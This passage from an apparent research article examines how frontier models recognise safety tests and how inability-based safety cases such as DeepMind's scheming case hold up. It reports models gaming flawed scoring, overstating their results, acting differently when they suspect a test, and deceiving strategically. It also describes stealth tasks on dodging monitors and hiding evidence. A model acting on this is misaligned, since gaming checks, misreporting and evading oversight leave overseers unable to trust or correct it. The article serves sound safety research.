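Anthropic's card states only that the models made these judgments "when prompted". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* says the institute asked after the interaction. If so, the model could judge from the whole conversation, whereas during the test it had seen only part of it. The question may also have given the model the idea that it was being tested. The 45.5% therefore measures what Opus 4.6 can work out when asked. The share of tests it recognised at the time could be lower, or higher if it recognised some tests but did not say so when asked.

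### How much of the rise is a readier "yes"

The card gives no false positive rate for the single interactions, so it doesn't reveal how often the models mistook real use for a test. The pairs provide some of the missing information. Every pair contains one evaluation, so a model can't improve its score just by calling more conversations evaluations. Signal detection theory has a formula for such choices:

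d′ = √2 × z(share of pairs answered correctly)

This gives a discriminability of about 0.4 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.8 for Opus 4.5 and 1.2 for Opus 4.6. If the same values hold for single interactions, Opus 4.5 would have mistaken about 2% of real conversations for tests, and Opus 4.6 about 10%. If Opus 4.6 had kept Opus 4.5's criterion for calling a conversation a test, its better discriminability would have raised recognition from 12.5% to only about 22%. The rest of the rise would come from a lower criterion.

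This rough estimate assumes that the pairs were no easier or harder than the single interactions, and that the models didn't favour whichever conversation came first. But it suggests that the change between the two models was smaller than the single-interaction figures imply, and that the 12.5% understated what Opus 4.5 could do. A model that correctly picks the evaluation in 72% of pairs has useful information about which conversations are tests, even if it rarely says so when shown a single conversation.

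The criterion also seems to have moved in different directions for different kinds of report. Opus 4.6 was more ready than Opus 4.5 to call something a test when asked but less ready to bring it up unprompted, so a single number for a model's "readiness to say yes" can't describe both kinds of report.

### Why mentions are hard to interpret

Other testers found that Opus 4.6 often mentioned being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received two early copies in January 2026. They mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic also ran Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another in invented scenarios. Across 362 scenarios per model, Opus 4.6 and other Claude models mentioned being tested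 more than other companies' models. The institute's 2.3% figure therefore depends heavily on the research tasks it used.

One possible reason for the fall from 11.0% is that training taught Opus 4.6 not to mention tests. Anthropic says it tried to avoid directly influencing the model's written reasoning during reinforcement learning. A technical error made rewards depend on the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, all of which involved requests for long reports on misuse, so a direct penalty for mentioning tests is unlikely to explain the fall. Indirect effects remain possible, since Opus 4.6 first learned to reason from examples that earlier Claude models had written.

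Removing mentions of evaluation awareness from training data doesn't reliably prevent them. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a short training run in which researchers had filtered every example with evaluation awareness out of the early data. Mentions still increased over the run. Hobbhahn expects this to happen by default at companies that train models with reinforcement learning, which makes the fall in mentions in Opus 4.6 harder to explain. Perhaps a more capable model recognises a test without having to reason about it in writing, but nobody has established this.

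Measurements also depend on what counts as a mention of being tested. OpenAI uses *metagaming* for a wider class of reasoning about how someone will check or grade the model's behaviour. For example, a model may follow an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation, without taking a view on whether it is in a test. Models also use words like "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, and may switch between stated beliefs within one piece of reasoning. Counting only statements such as "this is a test" will miss some of this reasoning, but a looser count will include models that merely know somebody is watching.

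### Readings from inside Claude

Anthropic's own measurements of Opus 4.6 support the institute's view that the model recognises tests more often than it mentions them. The company trained an Activation Oracle to explain Opus 4.6's activations in free text without being asked a particular question. It then gave Opus 4.6 a scenario with an opportunity for blackmail, chosen partly because the story is contrived. The researchers picked 50 random tokens from each response, had the oracle interpret the activations at each one, and asked another model whether the interpretation mentioned awareness of an evaluation. They counted a response as aware if at least one interpretation did.

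By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed "very high rates" of unverbalized evaluation awareness, including in responses that never mentioned a test. But the rule makes false positives likely. If the oracle wrongly mentioned an evaluation at only 2% of tokens, independently, about 64% of responses would count as aware. Errors within a response probably aren't independent, which would lower that figure. The card doesn't report a rate for ordinary conversations, which would show how much of the result comes from such errors. Oracles were also among the readouts that couldn't reliably predict when Donnelly and colleagues' specially trained model would mark a test.

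For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported a different internal measure. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript from the company's automated safety audits, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or higher. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

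The 43% counts only transcripts in which the readouts connect Mythos 5.2's awareness of being evaluated to a concrete choice or action, which a score of 6 requires. A score of 1 means that the readouts contain no sign of evaluation awareness. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and clear awareness that is not connected to anything the model does. The model could therefore have recognised a test in far more than 43% of transcripts.

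In the post, cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A transcript can score 6 because the model refused a harmful request it would otherwise have fulfilled, or because it was less cautious with a request it took to be fictional. These two cases would require opposite corrections to the audit's results. If telling the user that a scenario looks like a test also counts as a choice, some of the 43% may not matter for safety. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may flag a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real.

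### Reducing the awareness and watching the behaviour

Anthropic had tried to measure how recognising a test affected Opus 4.6's behaviour. The researchers built steering vectors from pairs of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other not, and pushed the model's activations away from the "test" side. They steered about as strongly as they could without producing odd text. The vector with the clearest effect came from contrasting an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with one simply having a conversation.

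In the automated audits, this vector reduced mentions of a test and moderately increased bad behaviour. The steered model more often helped with misuse and followed harmful instructions from its operator. Overall, it showed misaligned behaviour more often than the unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than Sonnet 4.5. Vectors built from unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, had much smaller effects, so the result wasn't due to steering in general.

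Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may behave worse in real use than in the audits, because real use gives it fewer reasons to suspect a test. Or suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in real use. Steering alone can't show which interpretation is right, because it removes the suspicion in both cases.

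In three scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research, frame someone for a crime or commit blackmail, bad behaviour stayed near zero under steering. This would be more reassuring if steering had removed the model's awareness that it was being tested. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated mentions of the test, but the oracle's readings suggest that the model still recognised it silently fairly often. If those readings are accurate, the experiment mostly compares a model that mentions the test with one that recognises it without saying so.

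The same difficulty affects experiments that edit a model's written reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing remarks about a test changed how often models took covert actions. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Deleting a sentence doesn't necessarily delete the recognition behind it, so a small effect can't establish that recognition is harmless. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that steering activations instead had significant effects on the safety behaviour of several open reasoning models, and that these effects differed from model to model.

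### Telling an agent about the test or about its purpose

A simpler way to study the effect is to tell the model that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, did this with OpenAI's safety tests for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks using tools. In each task, the agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. Hsu and Arnesen also compared the results with similar decisions in real use.

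All six models studied succeeded less often in the tests than in real use. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model will behave well only while it thinks it is being tested. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the rate substantially, in opposite directions. A tester who tried only the first statement would have concluded that evaluation awareness has no effect on these agents.

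Suppose, for example, that an agent responds properly to a warning in 60% of test runs. The tester then adds a line saying that this is an evaluation. In half of the runs, the agent assumes the evaluation is testing caution, and it responds properly 80% of the time. In the other half, it assumes the evaluation is testing whether it can finish the job whatever gets in the way, and it responds properly only 40% of the time. The average is still 60%, even though the line has changed what the agent does in many of the runs. The tester would see the change only by sorting the runs by what the agent took the objective to be.

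Telling the agent "you are being evaluated" might also have no effect because the agent already suspects a test, even if that suspicion has changed its behaviour. To measure the effect of the suspicion, the tester would have to compare these runs with runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

A model can recognise a safety test and still misjudge which behaviour the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that sees an evaluation is about alignment but doesn't realise that it is meant to refuse dangerous instructions. In the institute's tasks, such a model would count as having recognised the evaluation, even though recognising it could lead the model to behave worse.

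In the experiment with stated objectives, knowing the correct objective gives an agent a strong hint about the right response, so we would expect it to do better even if agents never speculated about objectives on their own. The evidence that they do speculate, and that it matters, comes instead from the link between wrong guesses and larger gaps. That link is based on six models, which may differ in other ways that affect both the guesses and the gaps.

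### One added line and Claude Fable 5.2

Telling at least one recent model that it was being tested did change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes an experiment with a *honeypot*, a test environment that contains a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. With the original prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the share fell to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line only lowered the share from 57% to 53%.

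In the post, peralice calls the results "very tentative" because the work took a couple of days. Such runs are expensive, so peralice tested only one line, in one environment, choosing the line as the most "telling" of the changes tried on earlier models. After a reader's comment, peralice also dropped the original title, which called Fable 5.2 paranoid.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. The added line says that the benchmark measures behaviour, which hints that the testers care about more than whether the agent completes the task. It therefore reveals more than the fact that the agent is in a test, but doesn't state the objective. Perhaps only Fable 5.2 drew the right conclusion from the hint, or perhaps both models understood it and only Fable 5.2 acted on it. Comparing this line with one that mentions a benchmark but not behaviour would show how much the hint contributes.

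Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 also responds to tests that nobody has announced. It took almost no shortcuts in most of peralice's honeypots, and its average rate across the whole set was about 10%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice found that on such tasks it exploited the scoring and overstated its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. If that holds up, the low rate in the honeypots reflects the model's ability to spot them more than its honesty. However, the ordinary task also came from a benchmark, so the model may be responding to how obvious the trap is rather than to whether it thinks it is being tested.

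According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two models are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The honeypot result is therefore one example of the information cheema found missing for Mythos 5.2, since it gives both the direction and the size of the effect. It can't fill the gap in the audit results, because the audits cover a much wider range of situations and the effect could differ in each.

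### No known answer for any single transcript

All four measures can err in both directions.

| Measure | How it can miss recognition | How it can suggest recognition that wasn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous mention | The model recognises the test but doesn't write it down | The model mentions a test in passing without believing it is in one |
| Answer when asked | The model is cautious about saying yes | The question prompts the suspicion, or the model says yes too readily |
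| Internal readout | The readout looks in the wrong place | The readout responds to text that merely looks like a test |
| Change in behaviour | The model behaves the same anyway, or wrong and right guesses cancel out | An added line works as an instruction |

To measure the size of these errors, researchers would need to know, for each transcript, whether the model recognised the test while it was working. Donnelly and colleagues point out that asking the model in a separate conversation changes the input, and that a "yes" there doesn't establish that it recognised the test in the original one. They add that knowing where a prompt came from doesn't establish this either.

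The institute's figures for Opus 4.6 therefore have two very different possible explanations. The model might recognise 45.5% of the tests as they happen and mention almost none of them, or it might recognise only the 2.3% it mentions and work out the others when asked. The institute found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, and that result would be much better evidence about real use in the second case. This difference matters for any safety case that cites the result.

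Experiments that tell the model it is in a test, in randomly chosen runs, avoid part of this problem. Researchers can establish that the added line changed the average behaviour without knowing in which runs the model recognised the test. But these experiments measure the effect of being told, and a model that has worked out for itself that it is in a test may respond differently.

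## Safety cases that rest on a missing ability

A model's good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about real use, because the model may have recognised the test. Arguing that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause harm seems to avoid this problem, since the argument holds whatever the model is inclined to do. The developer still has to show that the ability is missing, usually by citing tests that the model failed.

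Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind made such an argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). The argument concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A team of six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months examining the argument, as Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

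### Two premises

The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both basic situational awareness and *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed, at the level of the most skilled humans.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it tried. DeepMind was considering cases where the model sabotages the company's code, research or decisions while its staff are using it.

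Phuong and colleagues support the need for situational awareness by citing earlier writing on how an AI system might deceive its overseers. They support the need for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so they argue that a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. Their evidence for the second premise is a set of tests.

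Since a model needs both situational awareness and stealth, the developer only has to show that it lacks one of them. If the developer is right that the model lacks stealth, the safety case holds even if the conclusion about situational awareness is wrong. However, a single fault, such as poor elicitation, could have made both sets of tests miss an ability, so this protection is weaker than it looks.

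### What the model had to do

In the eleven situational awareness tasks, the model works as an agent on a Linux computer, with access to configuration files and sometimes to its own code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one called "Max Tokens", in which a setting severely limits how much the agent can write at a time. The agent gets a task that requires more, and can succeed only by noticing the limit and changing its own settings. According to Barrett and colleagues, nine of the eleven tasks follow this pattern. In the other two, the agent has to repair a broken tool or find information in log files.

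There were also five stealth tasks. In "Strategic Rule Breaking", the agent handles customer support tickets and can close them faster by breaking the rules, while another system occasionally checks for violations and penalises them. To get the best score, the agent has to work out how the checks operate and break the rules only when it won't be caught. Other tasks require it to hide evidence of its actions or to get prohibited content past an automated filter.

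Phuong and colleagues compared the model's stealth scores with those of human participants and set a pass rate for situational awareness. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on both. In November 2025, Google DeepMind reported results for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The new model had 50 attempts at each task and ran inside software that had it reason step by step and reflect on its plans. It solved three of the eleven situational awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two situational awareness tasks and a large drop on one stealth task. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro still lacked the necessary abilities.

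Fifty attempts are enough to reveal an ability that often works, but they can miss one that rarely does. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would fail all 50 attempts in about 60% of tests. But if a company's staff put it in 10,000 similar situations, it would succeed about 100 times. How much that matters depends on whether one success is enough to cause harm and whether the failed attempts would get the model caught.

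Phuong and colleagues name many weaknesses in their own safety case. The tasks may be too hard or too specific to reveal much about real sabotage. The study had few human participants, whose scores varied a lot, and the researchers call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Better software around the model could raise its scores, and the model might have recognised the tests or done badly on purpose. AI systems may also act faster than people, have more opportunities to do damage, or receive weaker oversight because oversight is expensive. Phuong and colleagues still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months.

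### Moderate and weak support

The reviewers judged each claim by how much more likely the test results would be if it were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the behaviours these situational awareness tasks measure. They found only weak support for the claim that matters to the safety case, which is that the model lacks basic situational awareness in deployment. They rated the corresponding claims about stealth the same way.

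One reason is that the eleven tasks are so alike that Barrett and colleagues count them as about three distinct tests of situational awareness. DeepMind's own account of the ability includes knowing facts about language models and their environment, using those facts, and seeking new information, but the tasks mostly test whether an agent changes a setting that blocks it.

Passing also requires skills other than situational awareness. A model could understand its situation and still fail because it uses tools badly or gives up too soon. It would also fail if it noticed the limit and left it alone, perhaps because post-training had taught it not to tamper with its own settings. The tests record whether the agent acted, so a failure is weak evidence that it didn't understand its situation.

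The tasks also leave out much of what a deployed model can use. Most take place in a single session, without memory or accumulated context. An assistant that keeps notes, searches documents and sees the output of many tools could learn about its situation gradually.

These ratings are judgments, and the reviewers didn't attach numbers to them because they considered any numbers too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its results "not directly useful". The team also judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although it could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case for that. Still, the reasons behind the ratings don't depend on the scale, and some can be checked directly, such as the fact that nine of the tasks share one solution.

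The reviewers' objections to the first premise are more mixed. They cite two disasters that required no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. DeepMind's main claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". These cases count against that claim as worded, because it doesn't mention scheming. They count for less against the narrower claim that the paper defends, because both were accidents. The Knight Capital loss is also below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion.

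The reviewers also call the case's tests thoughtful, commend DeepMind for releasing them publicly, and regard most of the gaps as typical of the field. If DeepMind had published only its conclusion that the model was safe, nobody outside the company could have found that eleven tests amounted to about three.

### How much a failed test should count

The value of a failed test depends on how often the test would catch the ability if it were there. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let s be the chance that the test catches it. Assume there are no false passes, so a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the ability is present is:

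p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 100 out of 200 models have the ability. A test that catches it 10% of the time finds ten of them. The other 90 fail, along with the 100 models that lack the ability, so failing the test only lowers the chance that a model has the ability from 50% to 47% (90 of 190). If the test catches the ability 90% of the time, only ten of the 110 models that fail have it, or 9%.

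The table extends the calculation to several failed tests, again starting from even odds.

| Chance that each test catches the ability | One failed test | Three independent failures | Ten independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Ten failures look very convincing in the last column only because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the ten tests were copies of one another, a model that failed one would fail them all, and the figures would not change after the first failure. DeepMind's nine similar tasks are somewhere between independent tests and copies. A model that never thinks of changing its settings would fail all nine for the same reason. If each test had a 50% chance of catching the ability, eleven independent failures would leave a 0.05% probability that the ability is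 present, while three would leave 11%.

If the same fault can affect every test, running more tests can rule out an ability only up to a point. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and a 20% chance that a shared fault, such as the wording of the instructions or the model's recognition that it is in a test, would hide the ability completely. Suppose also that each test otherwise catches it 90% of the time. If one test doesn't find the ability, the probability that the model has it falls to 22%. After ten such results it is about 17%, and a thousand would leave it there. Adding a different method would lower it much further. If fine-tuning the model also had a 20% chance of missing the ability, but for unrelated reasons, and both methods were otherwise perfect, finding nothing with either would leave a probability of about 4%.

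The probability that a model has the ability before it is tested matters as much as the test. If earlier evidence puts that probability at 90%, failing a test that detects the ability 90% of the time lowers it only to 47%.

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven tasks, which doesn't fit the assumption of no false passes. If only a model with situational awareness could solve these tasks, solving three would prove that it has some. DeepMind can reasonably reply that the ability comes in degrees and that a model that solves only three has too little of it to be dangerous. The argument then depends on DeepMind's thresholds, which are among the parts that Phuong and colleagues defend least.

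### Abilities a model can't use unaided

Researchers have found signs of self-knowledge in a model's activations when its answers showed none, and have brought out more self-knowledge through training. Perhaps the central dispute about these safety cases is whether such findings undermine the argument that a model lacks an ability.

There is a good argument for ignoring abilities that appear only under stronger elicitation. A safety case concerns a particular system in use, and nobody using a company's chatbot removes its refusal direction or adds a trained vector to its activations. A model that can't use information in its answers may also be unable to plan with it. A probe can also read distinctions that the model never uses. If every such distinction counted as an ability, no developer could claim that a model lacked one, and companies would have to build expensive safeguards against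 harmless models. When training is used to elicit an ability, the training itself may have added it. Evaluators recognise that too much caution is a problem. METR (2024), an independent organisation that tests AI models, tried to avoid being "overly conservative" when it designed an example testing protocol.

The weak point in this argument is the claim that the model can't use the information. Most tests show only that a model didn't report something, and a model can act on information that it doesn't report. Gemma 4, for example, withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, although on one set of questions its stated confidence hardly varied. A developer who relies on this claim to rule out an ability therefore has to test directly whether the model can use the information, in its choices and plans as well as its answers.

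Ordinary use can also give a model information that the test left out. A background document was enough to get Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to report injected concepts, and any user could paste one in. DeepMind's safety case covers use by an AI company's staff, so the model's everyday work could well include papers about testing AI models, the code for those tests and descriptions of monitoring systems.

Context can make the missing ability unnecessary. Barrett and colleagues describe employees who give an agent internal security documents or an account with excessive permissions. Such an agent doesn't have to discover how its environment works. It still has to use the information, and a model might be no better at that than at discovering it. Testers could find out by giving the model the relevant facts and checking only what it does with them.

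Later training can also make a hidden ability usable, and in password-locked models very little training was often enough. A developer might bring out situational awareness without meaning to. As Barrett and colleagues point out, an agent that understands its circumstances is more useful, so the company will be working to increase an ability that its safety case requires the model to lack.

A model's maximum ability may be a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour, so a high score under intense elicitation doesn't establish that the model will misbehave. Low rates of misbehaviour don't establish inability either, because they measure how often a model does something rather than whether it can. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports such rates: Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the AI tester was set up to attack the model's weaknesses.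 A developer who argues from ordinary behaviour needs to test under realistic conditions, while one who argues from inability needs the best elicitation available.

External testers of Gemini 3 Pro found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind still judged severe harm very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. If its tests had underestimated those abilities, that judgment would not have held in the circumstances where the model was known to deceive.

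Neither side is right about every hidden ability. A sensible rule would depend on what it took to bring the ability out and whether the same conditions could occur in deployment.

| What brought the ability out | Whether real use could supply it | How a safety case could treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording or a background document | Yes, even by accident | As present |
| Tools, memory or more attempts | Yes, if the product offers them | As present in that product |
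| Training on a few examples that don't contain the answers | Yes, if the developer or customers go on training the model | As present, unless the claim covers only one fixed version |
| Training on thousands of labelled examples | Mostly through deliberate effort | As absent for now, with a new test after related training |
| Changing the activations | Only for somebody with the model's files | As present if the developer releases the files |
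| A probe, with no effect on behaviour | Not by itself | As a reason to try other methods |

By this rule, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B can detect injected concepts, because a document was enough to bring out the ability. The detector that Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained with thousands of labelled examples wouldn't show that the model they started from had the ability.

### What rules and company policies require

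In the European Union, the most specific requirements are in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to help them comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can demonstrate compliance another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules was to begin on 2 August 2026. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing the model, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

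The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's requirements for elicitation and compares the practices of eight developers. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during tests. The methods must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the ways signatories expect it to be used. Such methods include fine-tuning the model and adjusting its prompts, the software and tools around it, and the computing power it can use on a task.

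Matching the abilities of people who might misuse the model makes sense for a biological weapons test, where the tester can try whatever a determined criminal would try, but scheming doesn't involve a person misusing the model. For situational awareness, the requirement to match expected use matters more, and it seems to rule out testing a model without memory or documents if the product will have both. But "state of the art" doesn't specify how much effort is required. If the field knows only weak ways to elicit self-knowledge, a company could meet the standard with a test that detects the ability 10% of the time.

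Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company's policy on severe risks, is less specific. It says the company seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" in its tests. *Scaffolding* is the software that lets a model plan and use tools, and *inference compute* is the computing power it uses while answering. The framework acknowledges that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting abilities than the company does. It makes an exception for AI research, on the grounds that no outsider is likely to try harder than DeepMind. That reasoning doesn't apply to situational awareness, because ordinary users can supply the missing context without trying to elicit anything.

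The framework defines a "tracked" level at which a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. If a model reaches none of the tracked or more serious "critical" levels, the company accepts the risk, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required". The company therefore needs no evidence beyond a failed test. Yet some of the protections against a mistaken result apply only to critical levels. For those, the company sets alert thresholds, which give warning before a model reaches the level, and requires a safety case once it does. The 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro had used almost the same definition of stealth and situational awareness for a critical level, though an exploratory one.

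OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Situational awareness is not one of them, so a test that misses it would not by itself change a model's rating in any tracked area.

Guidance for evaluators goes into more detail about why a model fails. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* advises on estimating abilities when there may be an elicitation gap, and lists checks on whether the results are meaningful. It distinguishes genuine failures from *spurious* ones, which have causes other than a lack of ability, such as a refusal or a broken tool. The guide warns that testers will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss genuine failures as spurious. Tests of self-knowledge carry a serious risk of error in both directions, because a model's denial of inner states might be a trained refusal that hides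 an ability, or it might be a correct answer.

### What a claim of absence would have to report

A developer who claims that an ability is missing should give outsiders enough information to estimate how often the tests would have detected it. Barrett and colleagues recommend disclosing the prompts, tools and scaffolding, how the developer chose the thresholds, and which measures against deliberate underperformance it did and didn't use. They also want the developer to state what evidence would overturn the conclusion and what changes would invalidate it. The table is an invented example of such a claim.

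| What to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | This version, without memory, can't work out from an office task whether anyone is monitoring it. |
| Methods tried | 40 prompts, six background documents, full tool access, fine-tuning on 500 examples and two kinds of probe |
| Effort | Three people for six weeks, with 200 attempts per task |
| Check against known abilities | The same methods found the ability in 18 of 20 models trained to have it and hide it, and in none of 20 similar models without it. |
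| Margin | The best score was 12%, and the danger threshold is 40%. New methods added at most 15 points to comparable scores in the past year. |
| Expiry | Four months, or earlier if the developer trains the model further or adds memory |

The check against known abilities is the most valuable item because it measures the test's chance of catching the ability, which would otherwise be a guess. Finding the known ability in 18 of 20 models suggests a detection rate of 90%. At that rate, if the odds were even beforehand, there would still be a 9% chance that the ability is present after the test fails to find it. With so few models, though, the true rate could be as low as about 68%, which would raise that chance to 24%. The chance could be higher still, because deliberately hidden abilities may be easier to recover than others.

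The margin has to allow for better elicitation of the same model and for improvement in the models released before the next test. In the example, adding the best recent gain to the current score gives 27%, still well short of 40%. A developer that had tried only one prompt would need a much larger margin.

A safety case should expire after certain events as well as after a set time. DeepMind's four-month limit gave outsiders a date to check, but the reviewers complain that no measurable condition would have ended the case sooner. For example, adding memory to a product could immediately make a test without memory irrelevant.

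Full disclosure has drawbacks. Published tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which might then pass without having the ability or learn to recognise the test. Some details would also help attackers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that companies describe what they withhold, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

### Which models could still support one

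A broad claim that the most capable models of late 2026 lack situational awareness is hardly credible. The results for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.2 make it much more likely than not, before any new test, that such a model has this ability. If it failed the test, a fault in the test would be a more plausible explanation than a missing ability.

Narrower claims may still hold. A capable model might recognise that it is in a test but be unable to tell which of its actions a monitor records. A developer could test that directly, with and without documents that describe the monitor. Small models built for one purpose, such as transcribing speech, are the best candidates for a broader claim, especially if they have no tools or memory and the developer doesn't train them further. Their activations may not contain the information, as in Villuri and colleagues' ant experiment, where even a probe could hardly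 recover the ant's final position.

An inability argument about a frontier model could also rest only on the model's lack of stealth, since DeepMind's first premise requires both abilities. The reviewers object that the model's surroundings can make up for this lack too. An agent that carries out a long series of harmless-looking steps may escape notice without being good at hiding. To answer this objection, a developer would have to test the whole system, including the monitors and the people who review the agent's work, not just the model.

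Once a model reaches the tracked level of these abilities, Google DeepMind plans to periodically assess the risk from its tendencies as well as its abilities, and may add safeguards such as monitoring its written reasoning. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has sections on elicitation, AI control, loss of control and alignment alongside its assessment of the tracked level. For a model at that level, a developer has to argue that the model wouldn't cause the harm or that safeguards would stop it. The argument that it wouldn't depends on how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, a question developers had seemed able to avoid by arguing inability.
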